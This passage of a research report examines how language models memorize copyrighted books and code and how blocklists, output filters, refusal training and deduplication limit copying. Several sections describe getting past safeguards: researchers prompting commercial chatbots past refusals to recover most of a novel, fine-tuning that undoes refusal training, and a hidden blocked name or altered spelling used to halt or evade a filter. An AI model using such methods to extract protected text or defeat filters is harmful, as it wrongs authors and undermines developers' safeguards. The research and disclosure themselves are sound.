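If k is 10, the model can be at most 1,024 times as likely as the safe model to reproduce the work. A model that has never seen a page of a novel is extremely unlikely to write it, so the risk would still be very small after a thousandfold increase. If k is 100, the limit rises to about 10^30 times, and the guarantee may offer little protection.

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, apply a version of this condition to existing models. They pair a capable "risky" model, which may have memorized protected books, with a smaller model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, both models give probabilities for the next token, and the system combines them:

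P(token) ∝ P_safe(token)^w × P_risky(token)^(1−w)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the system uses the risky model's probabilities unchanged, and as w approaches 1 it follows the safe model. The system chooses the smallest w that keeps the result within a budget for divergence from the safe model. Divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the combined probability and the safe model's probability. Any unused budget at one token carries over to later tokens.

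Most ordinary prose uses little of the budget because the two models often agree on it. When the risky model starts to recite a book, it assigns almost all the probability to tokens that the safe model rates as unlikely. Following the risky model would then use up the budget quickly, so the system gives more weight to the safe model. If the prompt looks memorized, the system starts with a smaller budget. He et al. added this because copying in their tests usually began near the start of the answer.

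The guarantee is that the total divergence over an answer, on average, stays within the budget. This is weaker than the strict condition, because an average can stay low even if the model occasionally copies a passage. One can work out what it promises for a particular passage. If the safe model would write the passage with probability q, and B is the budget up to the end of it, then the average guarantee implies

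P(copy) ≤ (B + ln 2) / ln(1/q)

Suppose the safe model gives the tokens of a 50-token passage an average probability of 5%. Then ln(1/q) is about 150. With a budget of 1 per token, B is 50, and the chance of copying could be as high as 34%. With a budget of 3 per token, the limit is above 100%, so it rules out nothing. He and colleagues tried budgets from 0.1 to 20, so at many of their settings the guarantee alone does little to rule out copying a passage like this.

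They also built a version with a strict limit. At a budget of 1 per token, it would keep the chance of outputting the same passage below 1 in 10^43. This version balanced fluency and protection better than the main version, but its answers were less factually accurate.

The experimental results are better than the average guarantee would suggest. He and colleagues tested six pairs of models on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels, using six measures of copying. They looked for settings that closed at least 75% of the gap between the risky model and the safe one, then compared how useful each method remained. For Llama 3.1 70B, paired with a safe model of 1.8 billion weights, the results were:

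| Method | Share of factual claims supported | Fluency (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 9% | 3.0 |
| MemFree | 37% | 3.18 |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.02 |

MemFree reached the 75% mark with only one of the six pairs, while Anchored Decoding reached it with all six. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged MemFree, because its list for each prompt came from a single retrieved passage. A method can also reach the 75% mark and still allow some copying. The tests used base models, which have not had the further training that turns them into chatbots.

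Anchored Decoding made Llama 3.1 70B only about 1.1 times slower, because the safe model is much smaller. That figure applies when the two models share a vocabulary. If they do not, a second version of the method can combine them one byte at a time, but this takes about four times as many steps for English text.

A larger drawback may be the loss of rare facts. The risky model may assign high probability to an obscure date that was not in the safe model's training data, and the system cannot distinguish this from memorized prose. He and colleagues expect a stronger safe model to reduce the problem.

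The method also depends on the safe model not having memorized protected text. A famous line from a novel can appear in an openly licensed blog post, and the safe model may then have memorized it. The method also requires the full token probabilities from both models, which many customers of commercial models can't get. It is not designed to handle protected text that a user puts in the prompt.

The budget also resets with every prompt, so near access-freeness alone does not limit what a user can collect over time. Cohen proves that a model can satisfy even the strict condition, however small k is, and still let a user reconstruct all its training data over many prompts. The proof uses a model built to leak a little information each time, so it does not show that Anchored Decoding would fail in this way. Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may be useful in practice.

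Cohen proposes a stronger standard that covers everything a user does with the model. It protects people who would have been very unlikely to copy a work if the model had never had access to it. Differentially private training can meet this standard if at most one training item derives from each copyrighted work. This fix would apply to the model's weights. Cohen describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest because the bound weakens as the data includes more copyrighted works.

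## What happened when Copilot and ChatGPT were patched with blocked strings?

GitHub and OpenAI have both blocked particular words to prevent unwanted output. GitHub blocked the name of a function that Copilot had copied from a video game, along with more than a thousand other terms. OpenAI blocked the names of several people, at least two of whom had complained that ChatGPT made false claims about them. Outsiders reconstructed both lists, so the problems the blocks caused are much better documented than the companies' reasons for choosing each word.

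### Copilot and the *Quake* function

In mid-2021, shortly after GitHub released a preview of Copilot, the programmer Armin Ronacher showed on Twitter that it could write out a square-root function from the video game *Quake III Arena*. Ippolito and colleagues later used the same function to test Copilot's duplicate filter. The function is famous for an odd "magic" constant, 0x5F3759DF, as *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique* (2025) explains. DeVault (2021), in *Is GitHub a derivative work of GPL'd software?*, describes Copilot's copy as verbatim. A reader's comment under *DeVault* (2022), an item on the Linux news site LWN, adds that the copy included a profane remark by the original programmer. Two programmers working independently would not add the same swear words, so the text almost certainly came from the training data.

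Copilot also got the licence wrong. The game's code is under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires published derivative works to use the same terms. According to the reader on LWN, Copilot added a BSD licence, which allows use in closed commercial products. DeVault, who founded a company that competes with GitHub, objected in a later post, *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering*, that the licence text also named the wrong author.

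Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, discovered that Copilot came with a list of 1,170 coded words, according to NYU's *Banned*. Copilot would not respond to input that contained one of these words, or show a suggestion that did. GitHub had stored the words as hashes, which hide them from anyone reading the list, but anyone can soon recover ordinary words by hashing guesses and checking for matches. Dolan-Gavitt's team identified 1,168 of the entries, according to the technology news site TechRecipe, and published them in a simple letter-substitution code so that the words would not turn up in searches.

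Most of the entries were slurs or politically sensitive terms. One was "q rsqrt", the name of the *Quake* function. TechRecipe connects this entry with the copyright criticism that followed Copilot's release. That is probably right, since there is no other obvious reason to block an inoffensive name, but it is an inference from the list and the timing.

Blocking the function's name left the copy in the model's weights intact. It was also a weak way to keep Copilot from outputting the function, which works equally well under any other name. Copilot could still complete the function in the 2022 tests, so if GitHub had updated the model by then, the newer model had also memorized it.

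The rest of the list caused more trouble for ordinary users. It included "man", "woman", "boy", "girl", "immigration", "liberal", "socialist", "Israel" and "Palestine". It also included "race", which programmers often use in "race condition", a fault that depends on the order in which two operations finish. Dolan-Gavitt told NYU that the approach was "not a very sophisticated approach—really just a list of bad words", and thought some entries were there to spare GitHub embarrassment rather than protect users from offensive text.

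Programmers ran into the problem when they wrote code about people. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub's forum, a user reported that Copilot stopped offering completions in files containing words such as "gender" or "sex". Another user worked in fashion, where software has to classify products and customers by age and gender. The user who opened the discussion accepted that GitHub might be worried about what a model trained on biased data would suggest, but objected that the behaviour was undocumented and affected most of the files in some projects.

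One would expect this from a filter that also checks input. Copilot reads the code around the cursor, so its input may include a customer database column called "gender" even when the programmer is working on something unrelated, such as delivery addresses. Users on other forums said that the prefix "trans_", short for "transaction", had the same effect. One of them thought GitHub had lifted the block, but was using Copilot Chat, and automatic completion still failed. These users' reports fit a list that contains "man" and "woman", but they do not prove that the list Dolan-Gavitt decoded was responsible.

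GitHub moved to a better kind of filter for copied code. Its optional duplicate filter of June 2022 compares the code itself, so it does not depend on a function's name. In August 2023, GitHub released a private beta of code referencing, which shows programmers the source of a match. GitHub says the search covers billions of files and has to finish within 10 to 20 milliseconds.

Code referencing addresses the licence problem in Ronacher's example more directly, but it does not always resolve it. GitHub found that matching code frequently appears in dozens or hundreds of repositories, often under conflicting licences. Neither feature was a substitute for the rest of the word list, which dealt with offensive language rather than copying.

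### How often Copilot's suggestions match public code

GitHub measured Copilot's copying before the *Quake* example became public, and published the results on June 30, 2021, four days before DeVault's post (GitHub, 2021). Nearly 300 employees used Copilot in their daily work during an internal trial, and the study examined all the Python suggestions they received up to May 7. It covered 396 "user weeks", meaning calendar weeks in which one person actively used Copilot on Python code.

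A program first looked for suggestions that shared a run of at least 60 "words" with the training code. Punctuation marks and brackets counted as words, but spaces and line breaks did not. An average line of code has about ten such words, so the threshold was roughly six lines. Code the programmer had already typed counted towards the 60 if it was part of the same match. The study's author then sorted the matches by hand, with help from other developers.

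| Stage of the study | Suggestions left |
|---|---|
| All Python suggestions | 453,780 |
| Matches of at least 60 words | 473 |
| After removing near repeats of the same case | 185 |
| After removing repetitive text, standard lists and conventional code | 41 |

The standard lists were things like prime numbers or the Greek alphabet. The conventional code solved tasks in the way nearly everyone would. GitHub called the remaining 41 cases recitations, about one for every 11,000 suggestions, or one for every ten weeks that a person used Copilot (95% confidence interval: 7 to 13 weeks).

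All 41 passages appeared in at least ten different files in the public code, and 35 of them in more than a hundred. In one case Copilot started an empty file with the GPL, which had appeared about 700,000 times during its training. Copilot mostly recited near the beginning of a file, where it had little of the programmer's own code to work from. GitHub later changed Copilot to make suggestions only once a file had a minimum amount of content, which would have prevented some of the recitations. This fix also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it doesn't need a list of protected text.

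The study is careful, and GitHub published the matching passages so that other people could classify them differently. But the participants were GitHub and Microsoft developers, some of whom worked on Python only part of the time, and the results may not apply to students or to other programming languages. A copied passage of five lines would usually fall below the threshold, and a longer one would too if small changes broke it into short runs. GitHub acknowledged that some copies would be hard for its tool to detect even when their source was obvious to a person.

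The study also measured Copilot's output during normal work, when hardly anyone was trying to make it reproduce memorized code. Ronacher's example is consistent with the study because Copilot can be very unlikely to reproduce a passage by accident and still reproduce it easily when someone types the opening of a famous function.

GitHub's more familiar figure, that fewer than 1% of suggestions match public code, is harder to interpret. In the 2023 announcement, GitHub attributes it to its own "previous research". Participants in the 2021 trial received an average of about 1,150 suggestions per user per week, so a 1% match rate would mean 11 or 12 matches a week. The rate in the study was about 0.1%, or slightly more than one match a week, and most of those matches were uninteresting. GitHub estimated that if it built the same search into Copilot, only about 17% of the alerts would be recitations.

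Match rates also vary widely around the average from user to user. GitHub reported in 2023 that it almost never saw matches when Copilot worked inside an existing application, but saw them far more often in empty or nearly empty files. Someone who writes many short practice programs would probably see more copied code than a professional who maintains one large system.

### The names that stopped ChatGPT

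The ChatGPT case began with false statements rather than copied text. In early 2023, ChatGPT falsely claimed that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Hood had exposed the bribery as a whistleblower. That April, Jonathan Turley, a law professor at George Washington University, described a similar experience in *Defamed by ChatGPT* (2023). ChatGPT had cited a *Washington Post* article to report that he was accused of sexual harassment on a trip. The article, the accusation and the trip were all made up.

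As far as anyone knows, no training document contained the accusation against Turley, so a filter had no original passage to match, and the most obvious string left to block was his name.

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same error for Turley and for Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies the internet. Users soon found that the names of Hood, television presenter David Faber, and Italian data-protection expert Guido Scorza also triggered it. ChatGPT displayed the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the conversation. When Entrepreneur tried it, the only option left was to regenerate the answer, which produced the same error.

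The models themselves could still produce the names. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Ars Technica, 2024) reports that the names did not trigger the error in OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build the models into their own products, or in the Playground, OpenAI's test site for developers. In ChatGPT, the error appeared even when the name was in the answer but not in the question. The Berkman Klein Center (2024), which Zittrain directs, quotes him as saying that ChatGPT failed on any question "for which my name is the answer". Most likely, the model wrote the name and a filter then stopped the output.

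These tests do not establish whether the models would still have made the false accusations. That would have required putting the original questions to the same models through the API. The tests do show how little of OpenAI's technology the block covered. In 2023, the *Washington Post* found that Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, repeated the false accusation against Turley. A filter inside ChatGPT would have had no effect on Bing.

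Like any word list, the block withheld accurate information along with the false. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) complains that for more than a year, people who tried to look him up got an immediate error. Most of the well-known commentator's long public record has nothing to do with the invented accusation. The block could also affect people who share a blocked name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student called David Mayer.

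OpenAI's filter was meant to prevent one kind of harm, but it created a small new vulnerability. Because any mention of a blocked name could end a conversation, a stranger could use one to interrupt someone else's work. Riley Goodside, an engineer at the data company Scale AI, demonstrated this with a picture of an equation that included "David Mayer" in barely legible type. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user might not have known why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could also keep ChatGPT from reading its pages by including a blocked name.

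OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer" within about a week of the first posts on Reddit, without retraining a model. That speed is the main attraction of a string-level patch, and it applies to adding names as well as removing them. Hood had given OpenAI 28 days to deal with the false claims, which is ample time to add a name to a filter. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* concedes that hard-coding names may be the cheapest way to avoid legal threats, but argues that the approach cannot scale. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, responding to a European privacy complaint, said it could not simply correct the personal data in question.

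The other five names still produced errors on December 4, 2024, when Cuthbertson (2024) reported on them in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. In April 2025, two years after Jonathan Turley's complaint, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, asked ChatGPT several times who he was and got the same error message each time. The group took this as evidence of political censorship, which its test cannot show, but the error itself was easy to check.

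### What OpenAI confirmed and what reporters inferred

OpenAI explained only one of the six names, David Mayer. A spokesperson told *The Guardian* that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name" and that it should not have been kept out of responses. The statement confirms that OpenAI had a tool that could stop a name from appearing. OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's questions about the other five names.

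Reporters therefore looked for something the people had in common. What they found varies a good deal from name to name:

| Name | On record | Still a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Threatened to sue; OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter the false statements; users saw the block in mid-2023 | Whether this was the first blocked name |
| Jonathan Turley | Complained publicly in April 2023; did not sue; says OpenAI never got in touch | Whether the complaint led to the block |
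| Guido Scorza | Wrote in 2023 about using European privacy law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted | Whether OpenAI blocked the name in response |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Did not ask for a block or threaten to sue | Any reason for the block |
| David Faber | No known complaint | Any reason for the block |
| David Mayer | OpenAI says a tool flagged the name by mistake | Which David Mayer, if any, the tool was meant to cover |

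The connection between a complaint and a block is strong for Hood, plausible for Turley and Scorza, and little more than speculation for Zittrain and Faber. Some complaints did not lead to a block. Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, but when Ars Technica tried his name, ChatGPT answered normally. Another theory was that OpenAI had blocked the names of people whose work the *New York Times* cites in its lawsuit, since Turley and Zittrain are among them. 404 Media tested this by entering the names of other writers cited in the lawsuit and got no errors.

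Techdirt accused Ars Technica of claiming to know why ChatGPT blocked the names when it had only the same guesses as everyone else. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in the comments that the filter dated from the agreement with Hood, and that OpenAI had read his reporting and never disputed it. But the article says only that this was "possibly" when the first name filter appeared, and OpenAI's silence is weak confirmation. The headline of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 855* also goes further than the evidence by linking the names to defamation lawsuits. Turley never sued, and nobody has found a lawsuit by Zittrain or Faber.

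### Later changes and similar cases

OpenAI now has a formal procedure for people who object to what ChatGPT produces about them. According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* (current version 2026), anyone, with or without an account, can ask the company to keep particular personal information out of ChatGPT's responses. The person has to prove their identity, link to the relevant conversations and explain what is wrong with the information. OpenAI then weighs the request against freedom of expression and the public interest. It says it cannot independently investigate disputed facts.

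On paper, this is a clear improvement on blocking a whole name. A person can object to one false claim without disappearing from the product, and there is a process for deciding who qualifies. But OpenAI does not explain how it carries out a successful request. It calls the result "removing your personal data from ChatGPT", but promises only that the data will not appear in responses. A filter, refusal training or an instruction to the model could each achieve that without removing anything from the weights.

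It is often hard to tell from the outside which of these methods a company has used. *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* (Moon, 2026) reported in July 2026 that ChatGPT had begun to decline requests to imitate well-known writers, living and dead. OpenAI could have done this with a list of authors' names or by training the model to refuse. One clue is how the system behaves when a name comes up in another context. The 2024 filter stopped ChatGPT at any mention of a blocked name, even in a class list, but a model trained to refuse imitation should still discuss the author's life.

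In 2026, Microsoft ran into the spelling problem on a small scale, in messages written by people rather than by a model. It was filtering the insult "Microslop" on the public chat server for Copilot, its AI assistant. PC Gamer reports that "Microsl0p", with a zero in place of the second "o", initially got through. Microsoft told Gizmodo that it had added temporary filters for certain terms to slow a spam campaign, and that it later locked the server while it worked on stronger safeguards. Unlike most chatbot users, these people were trying to defeat the filter. But a model can produce a variant spelling without anyone intending it, as Copilot did with the misspelled software licence in 2022.

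### How much harm the blocks prevented

These reports can't show how many copied functions or false accusations the blocks stopped. Reporters have nothing to write about when a block works, so the published cases are mostly failures and side effects. Some side effects probably go unreported too, because a programmer who gets no completion from Copilot may assume it had nothing to suggest.

GitHub's 2021 study came closest to allowing a proper estimate, because it recorded Copilot's suggestions before it had a duplicate filter. It found one recitation per ten user weeks. If GitHub repeated the study with the filter on and also searched for near copies, the difference from that baseline would indicate how much copying the filter prevents among ordinary users.

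There is no such baseline for the blocked names. An error message looks the same whether the model was about to repeat the accusation against Turley or summarize one of his books. If the model would have made the accusation in one answer out of a hundred, the filter withheld 99 harmless answers for every harmful one. Blocking the name looks much more reasonable if the model would have made the accusation in half of its answers. OpenAI could have estimated that rate by asking the model about Turley with the filter off.

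## Can memorized books still be recovered from models that refuse to recite them?

When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own hardware, without the output filter that runs on the company's servers. Refusal training is part of the weights, so it comes with the download, but further training can undo it. Some companies also publish the base model, which has had no refusal training. A book is therefore safest from recovery if the model never memorized it.

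### How much of a book open-weight models memorize

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and other developers used as training data. The researchers picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest to include popular books, obscure ones, and works by authors who were suing Meta.

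Their method applies the 50-token test to a whole book. They calculated the probability of an exact match for one passage, then moved ten characters forward and repeated this until they reached the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 of these overlapping passages. They counted a 50-token sequence as extractable if the probability was at least one in a thousand. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extractable 50-token sequence.

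Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Its coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta, was below 0.4% at every probability in the table below. The columns show how much of each book remains covered when the model has to be more likely to produce the exact text:

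| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

All three models had trained on both books, so a book's presence in the training data is weak evidence that a model can reproduce it. The average across Books3 is also a poor guide to any one book. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from the collection, yet it had memorized essentially all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*.

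Popular books tended to have higher coverage, probably because other websites quote and copy them. But the developer's training choices also matter. *The Alchemist* had 49.1% coverage in Llama 3.1 70B and less than 6% in models of similar size from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Low coverage can also be misleading. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B 800 tokens of context instead of 50.

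The researchers ran the same test on four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ended, to check that they were not counting lucky guesses. Only copyright notices and well-known quotations came near the threshold. The researchers also tested Phi 4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, on a Books3 title that Llama had partly memorized. Phi 4 could reproduce only the book's widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible.

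These tests recover a book in short pieces, and someone would need half of the book as prompts to obtain the other half. Cooper and colleagues also tried to generate a whole book. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter*, and it generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, using only those words and its own earlier output. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the copy scored 0.992. Most differences were in spacing, capitalization and the marking of italics. They call this an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested. It also involved a base model, so there was no refusal to overcome.

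### Four commercial models

Commercial chatbots are a harder test, because developers train them to refuse and may also filter their output. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover 13 books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They gave each model a short piece of a book's opening and asked it to continue. If that worked, they kept asking for more.

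The researchers measured the result using what they call near-verbatim recall. A program finds the word-for-word matches that occur in the same order in the output and the book. It joins matches separated by no more than two words and discards anything shorter than 20 words. Then it joins the remaining matches across gaps of up to ten words and keeps only passages with at least 100 matching words. Recall is the number of matching words in those passages divided by the length of the book. This standard is demanding and can miss copied text that appears out of order.

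Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when simply asked to. The researchers recovered 76.8% of the book from Gemini for $2.44, with a longest single passage of 9,070 words, and 70.3% from Grok for $8.16, with a longest passage of 6,337 words. They sometimes got past the other two models' refusals, recovering 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the first chapter, so its figure mostly reflects where it stopped and is weak evidence of how much it had memorized.

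Most other combinations of book and model yielded 10% or less. A typical book is probably even harder to recover, because the researchers mainly chose titles that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized. Even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok 3 came to about 3,700 words, though. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and none could continue even its opening.

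The researchers used different settings for each of the four models and mostly reported the single run that recovered the most text, so the figures are not a ranking of the models. They notified the four companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. At the end of that period, their procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### Llama before and after instruction tuning

Developers of commercial models usually keep the base model private, so outsiders can't compare what a model reproduces before and after chatbot training. But Meta published both the base and chatbot versions of Llama 3.1 405B. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested both on the same books, then retested the chatbot version after training it further on novels by Haruki Murakami, who wrote none of the test books.

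| Stage of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage of the tested books |
|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0% |
| After instruction tuning | 10.5–24.5% |
| After further training on other books | 49.7–80.3% |

Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow requests and answer as an assistant, and developers usually combine it with refusal training. It greatly reduced the copying here. But Murakami's novels do not contain the text of the other authors' books, so the further training could not have supplied the wording that came back. Most of it must have been in the weights throughout. Two French novels followed the same pattern, although the further training was entirely in English. In this report's terms, instruction tuning had suppressed the books. (A similar return of text after unlearning is called relearning.)

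A model can suppress memorized text without refusing a request. Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, which wrote what they asked for but in its own words. Given a summary of the opening of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, it produced a new scene with the same characters and events. Across 81 books, the longest passage it copied was 26 words. After further training, it reproduced most of *Coraline*, though its earlier responses would have given a user little reason to suspect it could.

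### What the coverage figure counts

Liu and colleagues use a much looser measure of coverage than the one in the open-weight study. It works as follows:

1. The researchers divide a book into excerpts of about 300 to 500 words, and GPT-4o summarizes each one.
2. The model under test writes 100 versions of each excerpt from its summary.
3. A program finds every run of five or more words that also appears anywhere in the book, and removes phrases that were already in the summary.
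4. A word in the book counts as covered if it falls within a remaining match from any of the versions.

For a book with 300 excerpts, the model writes 30,000 passages, which together are about a hundred times the length of the book. The measure pools all the passages, so 80% coverage does not mean that anyone obtained 80% of the book in readable form.

Most of the covered words are also in very short matches. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, either on Murakami or on other books by the author they were testing. They then assigned each covered word to the longest match that contained it:

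| Length of match | Trained on Murakami | Trained on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Average coverage was 48.5% after training on Murakami, so matches of 50 words or more covered only around 3% of an average book. But in GPT-4o, such matches covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*.

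Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the short matches are not valid evidence of memorization. Cooper, who worked on both earlier book studies, gives "two cups on the table" as an example of a phrase a good model could write without having seen the book. The usual standard is a match of 50 tokens, while five ordinary words usually come to fewer than ten. Even ten-token matches were sometimes just predictable text in the Wikipedia test by Cooper and colleagues.

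Cooper's other main objection is that the summaries reveal too much, including the names, the events and their order, and often some of the author's distinctive words. A model could combine these into a short phrase from the book without having memorized it. Removing phrases that appear word for word in the summary does not prevent this. Cooper also found that in 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no answer copied more than 20 consecutive words from the excerpt it was meant to match.

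Cooper was responding to an earlier version of the paper. The current version reports the match lengths above and estimates how much coverage arises by chance. When Liu and colleagues compared a book with a model's answers about an unrelated book, average coverage was 11.1%. Coverage after fine-tuning was well above that, so chance matches alone cannot explain it. But the model's answers were based on summaries of the unrelated book, so this comparison does not measure how much a summary of the right book raises coverage.

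Liu and colleagues also checked whether summaries that shared more with their excerpts led to longer copied passages, and found almost no relationship. This is good evidence that the summaries did not produce the long matches, which Cooper accepts as genuine anyway. It is weaker evidence that they did not produce the matches of five to nine words that make up most of the coverage. Cooper would prefer to test this by running the whole procedure on books published after the models' training data ended, where any coverage would have to come from something other than memorization.

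### The control with synthetic stories

To test whether any further training would bring the books back, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the three models on machine-written stories and tested them on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Coverage rose much less than after training on Murakami. Training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels had about the same effect as training on Murakami's. The researchers conclude that the models recover memorized text when the new training text resembles books in their earlier training data, and that learning the task is not enough.

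The control supports that explanation, but it also shows that coverage is a weak measure of memorization. Coverage in GPT-4o rose from 6.3% before any further training to 19.4% after training on the synthetic stories, while the longest copied run stayed at 18 words. Cooper points out that 19.4% cannot be both negligible in a control and evidence of substantial memorization elsewhere. The copying was not negligible in the other two models either. Gemini reached 28.2% coverage with a longest run of 64 words, and DeepSeek reached 20.3% with a longest run of 90.

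Cooper suggests another possible explanation for the difference between real and synthetic stories. Training on literary prose might make a model better at turning a detailed summary into the kind of sentence a novelist would write, which would increase the number of short matches. This could not plausibly explain a verbatim passage of 460 words, the longest that Liu and colleagues report from the three models. There is therefore strong evidence that further training can bring back long passages from some books, but much weaker evidence that it can bring back 80% or 90% of a book.

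Even for a book with high coverage, the matching pieces are scattered among other text and may be out of order. Someone would need the original both to write the summaries and to find the matches and put them in sequence. Cooper estimates that GPT-4o's answers for all 81 books cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book. These limits make the procedure a poor substitute for buying a novel, which also matters for fair use, a US defence to copyright claims. Ahmed and colleagues, however, recovered most of *Harry Potter* from Gemini for much less, and in order.

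### What happens to the filter

OpenAI and Google let customers fine-tune some of their models without downloading them. The company trains a separate version on the customer's examples and runs it on its own servers. Fine-tuning changes that version's weights and can weaken its refusal training, but the company can still check everything it writes.

| How people use the model | Refusal training | Developer's output filter |
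|---|---|---|
| On the developer's servers | Present, but can fail | Can check every answer |
| On the developer's servers, after fine-tuning | Further training can weaken it | Can still check every answer |
| From downloaded weights | Further training can weaken it | Absent |

Google's recitation check, which compares Gemini's output with existing sources, still worked after Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned the model. It returned empty answers for passages from at least ten of the books, including *The Kite Runner*, *Twilight* and *Sapiens*, and gave the title of the book it had detected. The empty answers lowered some of Gemini's coverage scores. An external filter can therefore keep working after fine-tuning has undone a model's refusal training, as long as the developer runs the system.

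The check recognized *Sapiens*, yet matches of 50 words or more in Gemini's answers still covered 41.6% of the book. Ahmed and colleagues also encountered the check in early runs with the original model, before they recovered three-quarters of *Harry Potter*. These were long, nearly exact copies of famous books, which should be the easiest for a filter to catch. The failures therefore reflect how Google applied its check more than the limits of matching text. A filter that had *Sapiens* in its index, ignored capitals and punctuation, and blocked every run of 50 words would have stopped all of those matches.

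Such a filter could also protect people who are not trying to copy anything. After fine-tuning, the models often reproduced a different part of the book from the one summarized. For GPT-4o, 39.9% of copied runs longer than 20 words came from a different part. With Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different summaries led to text from the same excerpt. Liu and colleagues warn that someone who fine-tunes a model to write in an author's style could publish that author's sentences without realizing it.

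Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot add a filter to the copies people have already downloaded. Hugging Face, a website that distributes open-weight models, recorded 105,029 downloads of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in May 2025 alone. Meta could publish a new version that has memorized less, but this would not change the existing copies.

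## What do deduplication, data removal and retraining take out of a model?

A developer cannot filter the output of a model that other people have downloaded, so it is best to limit memorization before or during training. The developer can remove repeated copies of a passage from the training data, remove the passage altogether, or change the training so that the model learns less of the exact wording. If the model already exists, the developer can delete the passage from the data and retrain the model from scratch.

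### How deduplication works

Text collected from the web is very repetitive. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence of wedding advice appeared 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, even though C4's creators had already removed many duplicates.

Lee and colleagues used two methods to find the rest. Exact-substring deduplication looks for long identical runs of text, even in documents that are otherwise different:

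1. The program joins all the documents into one very long text.
2. It sorts every position in that text alphabetically by what follows it. The sorted list is called a suffix array. For the word "banana", the list starts with the final "a", then "ana", then "anana".
3. Copies of the same passage end up next to each other in the list, because the text at each position begins in the same way. The program goes through the list once and compares neighbours.
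4. If two neighbours share at least 50 tokens, the program removes the shared run from one of the documents.

Near-duplicate deduplication compares whole documents. It can catch web pages that follow the same template but contain different dates or place names:

1. The program breaks each document into 5-grams.
2. It uses hash functions to turn the 5-grams into a signature of 9,000 numbers. The more 5-grams two documents share, the more of these numbers agree.
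3. It divides each signature into 450 groups of 20 numbers. Two documents become a possible match if they agree on every number in at least one group.
4. It counts the edits needed to turn one document into the other. If these come to less than 20% of the longer document's length, the program treats the two as duplicates and keeps only one.

If s is the share of all the 5-grams in two documents that appear in both, the chance that step 3 finds the pair is

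1 − (1 − s^20)^450

The probability of a match is 99.5% when s is 0.8, about 30% when s is 0.7 and 0.04% when s is 0.5. So the method is good at finding two versions of a whole page, but it will almost never match a novel with an essay that quotes a paragraph from it.

### What the first experiments found

Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion weights each, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. When the original model wrote without a prompt, 1.9% of its tokens belonged to copied runs of at least 50 tokens. The figure fell to 0.19% after near-duplicate deduplication and 0.14% after exact-substring deduplication. The models trained on deduplicated text predicted new text about as well as the original model, and sometimes better.

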